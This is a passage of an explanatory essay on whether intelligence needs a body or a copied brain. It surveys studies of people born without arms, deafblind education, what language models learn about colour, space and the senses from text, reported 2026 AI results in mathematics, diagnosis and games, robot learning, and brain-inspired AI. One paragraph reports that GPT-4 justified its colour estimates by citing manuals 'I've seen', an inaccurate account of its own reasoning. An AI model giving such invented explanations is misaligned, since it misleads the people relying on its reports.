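Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested people born with absent or severely shortened arms. In eight experiments, these participants were generally as good as other people at recognising, predicting and remembering arm movements, though their results varied.

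The researchers later tested three more people and partly changed their minds. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, compared eight people born without normal arms, one of whom also had no legs, with 27 people who had typical limbs. In the first experiment, an actress mimed 20 actions, such as playing a guitar, and participants watched longer and longer clips of each action until they recognised it. Both groups needed clips of about the same length.

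In the second experiment, the actor appeared only as 12 moving dots, one for each main joint. The seven participants with legs recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions and 18 out of 20 leg actions. The comparison group recognised 14 and 17. The participant without arms or legs did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. The difficulty with arm actions came from the dots, because nearly everyone recognised nearly all of the same actions in ordinary video.

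Experience of making a movement therefore seems to help people recognise it when they can see very little, but they do not need it under normal conditions. A study of people with facial paralysis, *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, supports this. Some participants had been unable to move their faces since birth, yet they recognised expressions as well as people without paralysis. They might have compensated with unusually good visual skills, so these cases show that people can recognise expressions without imitating them, but not necessarily that most people do.

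The participants were also less limited in their movement than "born without arms" suggests. Four of the eight had at least some fingers, one had fully working hands attached just below the shoulders, and all eight could move other parts of their bodies. The experiments tested whether people must have made a particular movement to recognise it, which is a much narrower question than whether a mind needs to have moved at all.

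### Learning language by touch

The American writer Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. In 1887 her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled "water" into one of Keller's hands while water from a pump ran over the other, and Keller realized that things have names. She later graduated from college and wrote several books.

In 2021 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, cited the education of deafblind people as evidence that language can make up for missing senses, and so perhaps for an AI system's lack of a body. Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev object in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?* that Helen Keller's education succeeded because it used the senses she still had. She learned the word "water" by feeling water. She had also been able to see and hear for her first year and a half, although she had learned little language by then.

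Efimov and his co-authors also discuss a Soviet case from the 1970s that seemed to be stronger evidence. Four deafblind students from a boarding school in Zagorsk graduated from Moscow State University. Supporters of the school's method said that all four had been deafblind from birth and had shown no sign of a mental life before they were taught. According to Efimov and colleagues, the students had lost their sight and hearing after learning to speak. Two could still hear a little, and the other two could see well enough to travel around the city alone. Dubrovsky was one of the main critics of the Zagorsk claims at the time, so this is one side's account.

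Keller is still impressive evidence that a person needs little sight or hearing to become highly educated. But such cases, like those of people who have lost limbs, do not show that a person could do without all senses and movement at once. Keller always had touch to connect words to things.

### What early language models learned from text

A language model trained only on text has no other senses to learn from. The best-known experiments used models that are now several generations old. The results still show what text contains, because a stronger model should be able to learn at least as much from the same text.

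In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested how language models such as Google's BERT, which had never processed an image, represent colour. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, so researchers can measure the distance between two words. Abdou's team compared the distances between colour words with those in a standard colour chart, which places colours according to how different they look to people. The two sets of distances matched much better than chance, especially for warm colours. For example, the models placed "red" closer to "orange" than to "green".

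Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark did a similar study, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024). They gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and recorded the models' internal activity. They then fitted a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict each place's latitude and longitude from this activity. The probe explained about 90% of the variation in location across the world for places not used to fit it. It did much worse within New York City. Other probes recovered when historical figures died and when artists released songs, films and books.

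A probe shows that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it to answer questions. Geography is also an easy test of what text can teach, because people learn where most countries are from books and maps rather than by visiting them. The colour result is more surprising, since most people learn colours by looking.

Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of concepts. They report that models can develop human-like concepts by predicting text alone, and that the models' representations resemble human judgements and patterns of human brain activity.

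*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model. The task was to say how many colours each of 60 objects would probably have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. One object in each pair had a reason to be colourful, such as attracting children.

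Sighted people's answers correlated at 0.72 on average with those of a second sighted group. Blind people's answers correlated at 0.59 with that group's, and GPT-4's correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects that had a reason to be colourful. Blind people often explained their answers by saying what the object's maker would have wanted. GPT-4 gave similar explanations, but it also referred to manuals "I've seen", so its explanations are poor evidence of how it reached its answers. GPT-4 also made some strange errors, such as giving scrapbooking tape far too many colours.

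Large models can do better than blind people at remembering particular colours. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 describes aardvarks as brown and the axolotl, a Mexican salamander, as pink. Text must therefore contain a lot about animals' colours, even if any one person hears too little of it to learn them. But smaller models sometimes describe bananas as green. People rarely write that a banana is yellow, so unusual colours are overrepresented in text.

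### Comparing people and models on thousands of words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used two existing collections of ratings by about 4,300 people, who had rated, for example, how pleasant a flower is, how much one experiences it by smell, and how much one experiences it by moving the torso. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, all early versions from around 2023, to rate the same words. The questions about senses and movement covered about 4,400 words.

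At first the models replied that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers asked instead how much "human beings" experience each thing. The study therefore measured what the models had learned about human experience, not whether they have experiences themselves.

Xu's team compared the correlation between a model's ratings and one person's with the correlation between two people's ratings. GPT-4 agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other on all seven general qualities, such as pleasantness and size, and on four of the six senses, but on only two of the five kinds of movement. GPT-3.5 did so on four of the general qualities and on none of the senses or movements.

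The table shows the gap for some of these qualities, in standard deviations. Zero means the model agreed with a person as well as another person would. A positive number means it agreed less well, and a negative number means it agreed better.

| Quality | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
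| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Hand and arm movement | 1.16 | −0.40 | 2.19 | 1.85 |
| Torso movement | 1.03 | 0.36 | 1.49 | 1.88 |

Three of the four models were clearly worse at the senses and movement than at general qualities, as defenders of embodiment would expect. GPT-4's gaps were much smaller. The comparison slightly favors models, because they tend to give typical answers, which usually agree with each person's answers better than another individual's would. Another of Xu's tests, which was stricter, combined all the ratings of one type to check whether models and people judged the same pairs of words to be similar. On that test, even GPT-4 matched people much less well on movement than on the senses.

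The size of the gap between models and people also depends on how researchers question the models. In a more recent experiment, 21 models listed the properties of abstract concepts, and their answers were much less related to bodily and emotional experience than people's. When the same researchers asked models to rate concepts directly, the models came much closer to people. The researchers also found internal features related to this kind of experience in Google's Gemma models. Current models may therefore contain a good deal of information about human experience that they don't use unless asked. Failing to use it unprompted matters more for having a human-like mind than for competence, since a user can always ask for it.

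### Did training on images close the gap?

Xu's team compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 and PaLM with Gemini, treating the first model in each pair as text-only and the second as trained on images too. The image-trained models improved most on the qualities closest to vision. How closely a quality was related to vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement between OpenAI's models and 26% between Google's. The image-trained models also improved on touch, and the researchers suggest that knowledge gained from images may spread to related senses.

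There is good reason to doubt that images caused most of this improvement. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images, and OpenAI has published few details. In the table, its gap shrank more for taste (2.74) than for sight (1.91), although pictures don't convey taste. Google's models improved only slightly on either. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a newer text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

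It is unclear whether GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text. Xu counts it as trained on both, but Hauptman's team used a version from almost the same date and described it as trained exclusively on text. Either half of Xu's evidence about images is invalid, or Hauptman's experiment does not show what a model can learn from text alone.

Other experiments suggest that images make a modest difference. Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's models to judge how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes were. Models working from text reproduced the colour wheel and the way musical notes repeat at each octave, and training on images gave GPT-4 no particular advantage on visual questions. Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas ran a better-controlled test in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2024). They trained similar small models with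 and without images, and found that images helped with learning what words mean almost only when the models had little text to learn from. Images may therefore be a faster way to learn some things that a model could also learn from enough text.

None of these experiments tested movement properly, because a picture does not respond to what the model does. To test whether movement matters, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in whether they have controlled a real or simulated body, by asking them about physical situations that are rare in text.

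### Borrowed experience

The main objection to the experiments with text-only models is that the text itself depends on bodily experience. The people who wrote it had tasted lemons, burned their fingers and climbed stairs. "Lemon" often appears near "yellow" and "sour" because lemons look yellow and taste sour to people. Some researchers therefore describe language as a surrogate body for these models. Developers add more human experience when they pay people to rate a model's answers, because the raters also rely on what they have seen and done.

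The objection can be set out as an argument:

1. A text-only model learns about colour from patterns in what people write.
2. Those patterns exist because many of the writers could see.
3. If nobody had ever seen anything, the text would contain no such patterns, and the model would learn nothing about how colours look.
4. The model's success therefore does not show that a mind could learn about colour without anyone's experience. It shows that a system can learn from experience that others have had.

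This is convincing for colour, taste and the feeling of walking, but less so for chess, because some programs mastered the game by trial and error without learning from human games.

People also rely on other people's experience, as blind people do when they learn about colour from sighted people, and a brain emulation would start with the experience of the person it copied. It therefore matters whether the sensorimotor claim is that every intelligent system must have sensed and acted for itself, or only that somebody must have done so.

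The experiments with models are evidence against the first version for a wide range of knowledge, though they do not refute it for all the work an adult does. They are not evidence against the second version. But the second version barely restricts engineers, because people have already had the experience and recorded much of it in text, pictures and video.

Borrowing has limits. Nobody can borrow experience that no one has had, so somebody still has to test a new drug or sit in a new chair. People also leave out of their writing what they expect readers to know, such as the usual colour of a banana, and what they cannot put into words, such as how tightly to hold an egg. Xu and colleagues suggest that models may have done worst on movement because people seldom describe their movements, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Better recordings of how people move should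 close the gap if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, models would need to control a body themselves, at least in simulation.

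## What can AI do without copying a brain or having a body?

AI built from scratch allows a more direct test of what intelligence requires. If a machine with neither a copied brain nor a body can do a task, the task requires neither. By late 2026, such machines had settled famous problems in mathematics, outscored general doctors on difficult simulated cases and written large programs. Robots were further behind in physical skill, even though they have bodies.

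### A five-page counterexample

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper that settled the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. An internal research version of Claude found the proof.

A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a flat part of the space, such as a line or plane through the origin, that the operator maps into itself. For example, rotating ordinary space about a vertical axis through the origin maps the axis to itself and the horizontal plane through the origin to itself. Mathematicians use invariant subspaces to break a complicated operator into simpler pieces.

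The problem concerns the Hilbert space ℓ². Its points are infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes add up to a finite total. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on ℓ², meaning one that never stretches a point by more than some fixed factor, has a closed invariant subspace besides the origin and the whole space. ("Closed" means that the subspace contains the limits of its own sequences.) One simple operator shifts every number one place to the right:

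(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) → (0, x₁, x₂, …)

It keeps no line in place, but it does have an invariant subspace, the set of all lists that begin with 0.

Claude proved that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is not always yes, although experts had claimed proofs that it is. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, recounts that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in 2013 and withdrew it after someone found a gap. Per Enflo posted another claimed proof in 2023.

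To do so, it needed an operator T with an extreme property. Take any point x except the origin and apply T repeatedly to get x, Tx, T²x and so on. Sums of multiples of these points must come as close as one likes to every point in the space, because otherwise the points they can approach would form an invariant subspace. In outline, the proof goes like this:

1. Start with a nilpotent operator on a space with finitely many dimensions. "Nilpotent" means that applying it enough times sends every point to zero.
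2. Extend it to an operator on the whole of ℓ², and do the same for larger and larger finite spaces.
3. Link copies of the same finite block with small perturbations.
4. Keep the changes small enough for the operators to converge to a single operator T.
5. Suppose that T has an invariant subspace of the forbidden kind, and derive a contradiction.

The difficulty is that every operator in the sequence has an invariant subspace, namely the finite space it extends, but the limit must have none. The easier route of using operators with finite-dimensional output fails because their limit would be a compact operator, and Aronszajn and Smith proved in 1954 that compact operators always have invariant subspaces.

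Claude borrowed part of the idea from OpenAI, which had published a result in October on hyperinvariant subspaces, those that every operator commuting with T maps into themselves. That was a more modest goal, because an operator can lack hyperinvariant subspaces and still have invariant ones. OpenAI's construction kept its blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator. Any such projection creates an invariant subspace, so the construction could not solve the full problem as it stood. Claude read OpenAI's result on 5 November, and by 14 November it had a proof that used small links between the blocks instead. Changing the feature that makes a method fall short is a normal part of research mathematics.

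Claude also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones. People have to check separately that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because a computer cannot. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirms that the statement concerns Hilbert space and not the more general Banach spaces, for which Enflo and Charles Read had found counterexamples in the 1980s. When the auditors made the statement false by deleting the requirement that the subspace be closed, Lean rejected the altered proof.

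This result shows that original mathematics does not require a copied brain or a body of one's own. The work may still have depended on human experience, since Claude learned its mathematics from people, whose spatial intuitions may have shaped the subject.

### How much did people help?

A mathematical success is better evidence of what machines can do if people did little of the thinking. How much of the thinking people did varied considerably across the 2026 results.

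Anthropic has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a new algorithm for 3-SAT, and it reports that an AI model found the core of the algorithm in 14 million output tokens, or roughly ten million words. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, the best method before October took about 1.307^n steps for n variables. Researchers had been lowering the base of that power, and the hypothesis implied that they would eventually reach a floor above 1. The new algorithm shows that there is no such floor. It can also count all the solutions, which is a harder problem.

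People had a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, found the proof in November while working with Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that it takes up more than 250,000 pages and comes with millions of lines of Lean. Because the proof was a collaboration, it is weaker evidence about what AI could do alone. Anthropic says that when Claude obtained an earlier result on the related zeta function in August, it was sceptical of its own finding and continued only after some encouraging prompts.

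Released models have these abilities too. In July, Alpöge and the publicly available Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture of 1939. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* explains that the conjecture says a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed by another polynomial map, and that they found one in three dimensions that can't be. In November, three computer scientists published the first deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. They said GPT-6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas, which they had checked and simplified.

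Another result from November shows that the machines can do more than find a clever example. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works them out for the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9:

- determinant: 1·(45 − 48) − 2·(36 − 42) + 3·(32 − 35) = 0;
- permanent: 1·(45 + 48) + 2·(36 + 42) + 3·(32 + 35) = 450.

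The formulas for the determinant and the permanent differ only in their signs, but there are fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large table and nobody had found one for the permanent. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only addition and multiplication could calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the table's size. Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of this conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November.

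Proving that no fast method exists means ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. This eventually exceeds every fixed power n^k, which equals exp(k·log n). Both proofs seem to compress the calculation somehow and then use diagonalisation, an old technique that constructs an object differing from every item on a list. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge said the work went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques.

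### Diagnosis and software

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers and the work doesn't involve handling physical objects. Medicine is a harder test. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. In this system, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis.

Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to 박 (2026) in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Doctors got 22% right without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency departments, the tool scored 80% and doctors 47%.

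The doctors were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would normally give cases like the journal's to specialists or a team, so the study does not show that MAI-DxO is better than the best available human care. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

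Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that much of the improvement came from better underlying language models rather than from the panel. The best results came from using OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. So a system that has never been ill or examined anyone can choose useful tests and work out what the findings mean. But somebody else had already felt the patient's abdomen and listened to the heart, so the study tests reasoning from findings, which is a large part of a doctor's cognitive work, but not the physical skill of collecting them.

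Software development tests whether a machine can keep working towards a goal. METR, which evaluates AI, measures how long tasks take skilled people and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In early 2025 that length was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. To do that, an agent has to divide the work into steps, run its code, read the error messages and change its plan when something fails. It can get this feedback on its actions without a body.

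### Learning an unfamiliar game

A sceptic could say that all these systems were trained on a great deal of text about mathematics, medicine and programming. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is designed to remove that advantage. Each of its environments is a small computer game without instructions. The player must find out by experiment what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning.

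ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to two arguments against AI built from scratch. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith predicted that trained networks would fail in unfamiliar situations, and a player cannot get far in the test's games by remembering the answers to old problems. Defenders of embodiment argue that intelligence depends on acting and seeing what changes, which the games also require.

At launch, people could solve all the environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup. This shows that a language model with suitable software around it can learn games of this kind, though the gap between the two scores shows that a good deal still depended on the setup. The standard setup gives the fairer figure for comparing models.

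Within eight months, AI went from failing almost the whole test to solving most of it. OpenAI achieved this without copying a brain or giving the model a physical body. This is strong evidence that a machine can learn by acting in a purely digital environment. It is still compatible with the weaker claim that some closed loop of action and feedback is necessary, because the games provide one. The games are also much tidier than ordinary life, with consistent rules and a definite end.

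### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

If bodily experience matters at all, it should matter most for handling objects. Robots have made real progress at this but still have difficulty in unfamiliar surroundings, much as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

The usual approach is to take a network already trained on text and images and train it further to output robot movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, was an early example. Its robot data consisted of about 130,000 demonstrations that 13 robots had collected over 17 months for an earlier project. In situations absent from those data, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1, which had learned from the robot data without the same training on text and images. RT-2 was also a far larger network, so its size may explain part of the improvement.

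Training on text and images mostly gave RT-2 knowledge of what things are. It could pick up a toy dinosaur when asked for the extinct animal, though its training included no demonstration of this. It did not learn any new kinds of movement, but it could use the ones in its robot data in new situations.

A 2025 experiment by the company Physical Intelligence supports this division. Its π0.5 model controlled a two-armed robot on wheels, which tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. Some tasks took 10 to 15 minutes. The training data included only about 400 hours of wheeled robots doing household work, and in the first stage of training 97.6% of the examples came from elsewhere, including other types of robot and the web. When the researchers retrained the model without the data from other robots, it became much worse at the chores. When they left out the web data instead,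 it did about as well at the chores overall but became worse at finding unfamiliar objects that people asked for.

The experiment is good evidence that physical experience improves practical skill. It also shows that the experience doesn't have to come from the robot's own body, because data from differently shaped robots helped.

Household work as a whole is much harder than these successes suggest. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams trained simulated robots on 50 household activities, using 10,000 demonstrations that people had given by remote control. The winning entry, which built on π0.5, earned 26% of the available marks, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Robots do better when they repeat the same task. For example, the company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory.

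Robot learning changes quickly, so today's systems may do considerably better than those of 2025. But in October 2026, Yann LeCun still cited household tasks as an example of AI's weaknesses.

### What a failure does and does not show

It is tempting to conclude that machines fail at housework because they lack what people have, and that copying a brain or living in a body would fix it. The reasoning would be:

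1. People can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, and they have human brains and bodies.
2. Current AI systems can't do it reliably.
3. Current AI systems lack a human brain or body.
4. Therefore they need one.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the systems differ from people in many other ways. They may have too little data, poor sensors, clumsy hands, an unsuitable training method or too little computing power. In March 2026, somebody could have used the same reasoning about ARC-AGI-3 to argue that language models needed bodies to learn unfamiliar games, but they would have been proved wrong by November.

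The argument is especially weak for robots. A robot that drops a cup already has a body, so the lack of one cannot be the reason. It might need more practice, better touch sensors or a mechanism that brains have and its network lacks. To find out which, researchers would have to add one of these while keeping everything else the same. Physical Intelligence ran a similar test by removing one source of data at a time. Nobody can yet run this kind of experiment with a copied human brain.

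A success supports a firmer conclusion, but a narrow one. It shows that a task doesn't require something only if the machine did the task and lacked that thing. MAI-DxO lacked a body but did not examine patients, so its success doesn't show that examining patients can be done without a body. The networks behind all these systems lack spikes and brain chemistry, so their successes are evidence that the tasks they did don't require those mechanisms. But the networks learn by adjusting connections, as brains do, so their successes are not evidence against the claim that intelligence requires adjustable connections.

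### Do the tests miss what matters?

Sceptics can accept all of these results and still object that an adult's work is more open-ended than any benchmark. A benchmark has a stated task and a way to score it. At work, people often have to decide what the problem is, ask for missing information, notice when a request makes no sense, and deal with the results of their decisions for months. A machine could do very well at predefined tasks and still be unable to hold a job.

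Automatic test scores can overstate how useful an AI's work is. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the code that METR reviewed was ready to use without changes. The code often lacked proper documentation or tests of its own. That model is now several generations old, so the experiment does not show what current systems can do.

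The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, comes closer to what sceptics want. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the AI system's version. In October 2025 the best system produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of the projects. That figure is more than a year old, and ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a low score can change in less time. But even these projects came with a written brief and did not require anyone to stay in a job.

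Better evidence would come from giving an AI system and a newly hired person the same unfamiliar job for several months, with the same tools and the same access to colleagues. The people who depend on the work would judge it without knowing who had done it. The trial would also have to record how often someone stepped in to define a task or correct a mistake, because good results from the AI might be due to that help.

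If AI systems without bodies did as well as people across a wide range of such jobs, it would be very hard to argue that competence requires a body. If they kept failing mainly in physical situations, such as advising a caller how to move an injured person, that would support the sensorimotor claim, particularly if training in a simulated or real body then fixed the problem. If they had just as much trouble with legal research and accounting, that would suggest some other cause.

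## Might AI need the brain's ways of learning without needing a copy?

If AI systems struggled as much with accounting as with physical emergencies, the cause might be how they learn rather than their lack of a body. Some neuroscientists think general intelligence needs certain principles of the brain, such as useful structure at birth or learning that never stops, but not a particular brain's wiring or chemistry.

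The history of AI supports a modest version of this position, that the brain is a good source of ideas. A stronger version, that no machine will match people without those ideas, is harder to defend given recent language models.

### What AI took from neuroscience

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the number of possible designs for an intelligent machine is enormous and that very few would work, so it makes sense to study the one example that does. They wanted to borrow the brain's algorithms rather than the details of its cells. They traced several important methods to research on brains and animals:

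- Convolution came from recordings of single cells in the visual cortex. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in a picture and then pools the results from neighbouring positions, so it can recognise a cat wherever the cat appears.
- Reinforcement learning came from experiments on how animals learn to expect rewards.
- Experience replay came from research on the hippocampus, a region that repeats patterns of activity from recent events during rest. DeepMind's DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, similarly stored past moments of play and trained on them again later.

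The link with animals is clearest in temporal-difference learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. After each step, the learner calculates an error:

δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the total reward the learner expects from its current situation s, r is the reward it gets from the next step, and V(s′) is the total it expects from the situation it reaches. The number γ, usually slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If δ is positive, the step went better than expected and the learner raises V(s). The rule explains why an animal that knows a bell means food can learn to value a light that comes before the bell.

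Current language models depend on two methods that owe much less to neuroscience. One is backpropagation, an application of calculus that sends precise error signals backwards through a network. Nobody has found synapses that do this, although some researchers think brains achieve something similar in another way. But Hassabis and his co-authors point out that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to see what backpropagation meant for AI.

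The other is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation. For each word, a transformer calculates how relevant the other words in a passage are and combines information from them accordingly. Engineers call this "attention", and *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) describes it as loosely inspired by attention in the brain. But a major reason for the transformer's success is that it lets computer chips process all the words of a training passage at once, whereas people hear or read words in order.

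### A genome too small for the wiring

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State, defends the stronger version of the brain-inspired position. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, observes that many animals can do a great deal with almost no experience. A colt walks within hours of birth. Deer mice that grow up with foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. He concludes that evolution gives animals much of the structure they need, but the human genome cannot contain a list of the brain's connections:

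- genome: 3×10^9 letters × 2 bits ≈ 6×10^9 bits, or a little under a gigabyte;
- list of connections: 10^14 synapses × 37 bits ≈ 3.7×10^15 bits.

It takes about 37 bits to pick out one target from 10^11 neurons, so a list of every connection in the brain would be about 600,000 times too long for the genome. The genome must instead contain rules for growing a brain. A rule can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size.

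Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and thinks it may be an advantage, because the genome has room only for fairly general rules. These rules produce an initial structure, and experience fills in the details. For example, a young rat's brain begins to map its surroundings the first time the rat leaves the nest, but the map's contents depend on where the rat goes. On this view, training a network from random weights has to supply both the structure that evolution gave the brain and what an animal learns when it is young.

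The middle position also differs greatly from emulation in the amount of data involved. A copy of one person's brain needs petabytes of data on its synapses, while the inherited instructions for building a brain fit in about a gigabyte. Those instructions are not enough on their own, though, because a cell and a growing body have to interpret them.

Zador's group later tested the idea on artificial networks. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a small network as the "genome" of a larger one. Given the labels of any two neurons in the larger network, the small network calculated how strongly to connect them. The experiment went like this:

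1. Train the larger network for a few steps to recognise handwritten digits.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the larger one's connection strengths.
3. Replace the larger network's connections with the small network's approximations.
4. Repeat.

About 2,000 numbers were eventually enough to specify 600,000 connections. The resulting network recognised 94% of the digits before any further training, compared with 10% for a random network and 98% for a fully trained one.

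This is good evidence that a small genome can carry a complex ability, but not that the bottleneck produces faster learners. In a test with colour photographs, the compressed network started ahead of one with random weights but then improved at the same rate. The digit network's genome slightly slowed learning when the researchers switched to pictures of clothing. Moving from photographs to house numbers worked better, but only when they reused the early layers. According to *Complex computation from developmental priors*, researchers had not yet systematically discovered powerful network designs by imitating evolution.

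Zador responds to the usual comparison with aeroplanes, which fly without copying birds, by pointing out that a plane cannot dive into water to catch a fish or swoop silently on a mouse. He thinks "general" intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, so only a machine with a brain-like structure could have them all.

In 2019, Anthony Zador wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old's abilities in language, reasoning or common sense. Transformers have since gone far beyond a four-year-old in language and reasoning without the innate structure he described, which is strong evidence against his argument where those two abilities are concerned. His argument remains more plausible for his physical examples, such as building a nest or loading a dishwasher.

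### Starting with a mouse

The embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal has to pass for a real one, focuses on those physical abilities. Each species has its own test, so an artificial beaver would have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Researchers would start with worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates. In 2023 Zador and colleagues said that no AI system was close to passing.

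Like Rodney Brooks, they argue from evolution that perception and movement account for most of the difficulty of building intelligence, so the step from a mouse to a person should be comparatively small. The plan may well lead to better robots, but AI has not developed in that order. Programs were proving new theorems before any robot could match a squirrel's abilities. How long an ability took to evolve is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer, partly because AI can learn from human writing, which evolution didn't have.

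### Learning systems and innate drives

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, makes a different case for brain-like AI in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He divides the brain into two parts. The "learning subsystem", about 96% of the brain by volume, includes the cortex and cerebellum. He thinks it starts life with good learning algorithms but no useful knowledge. The "steering subsystem", mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains innate reactions and drives, such as hunger, pain and an interest in other people. It sends the learning subsystem signals about what is going well or badly.

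If Byrnes is right, engineers need the brain's learning algorithm and a set of drives, but not an adult's connectome, which would mostly record what one person had learned. The algorithm would supply the competence, but a human-like mind would also need human-like drives. Without them, a machine might do any job well and still care about nothing that people care about, which is the danger that most concerns Byrnes.

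Byrnes and Zador agree that evolution supplies essential structure but disagree about where in the brain it is. Newborns, for example, prefer to look at faces. Zador treats this as a sign of innate circuitry for recognising faces, including in the cortex. On Byrnes's account, a crude detector in the brainstem could turn the baby's eyes towards faces, and the cortex could learn the rest. The main weakness of Byrnes's proposal is that nobody has worked out the cortex's learning algorithm, so nobody can check whether it would do better than existing methods.

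### How many words does a learner need?

Defenders of brain-inspired AI usually say that brains learn from less data than AI does, keep learning without losing old skills, and use little energy.

Children learn language from far less data than large language models do. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that children need fewer than 100 million words. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite evidence that children handle grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. Developers typically train large language models on trillions of words. Ten trillion words would be 200,000 times what a child has heard by that age.

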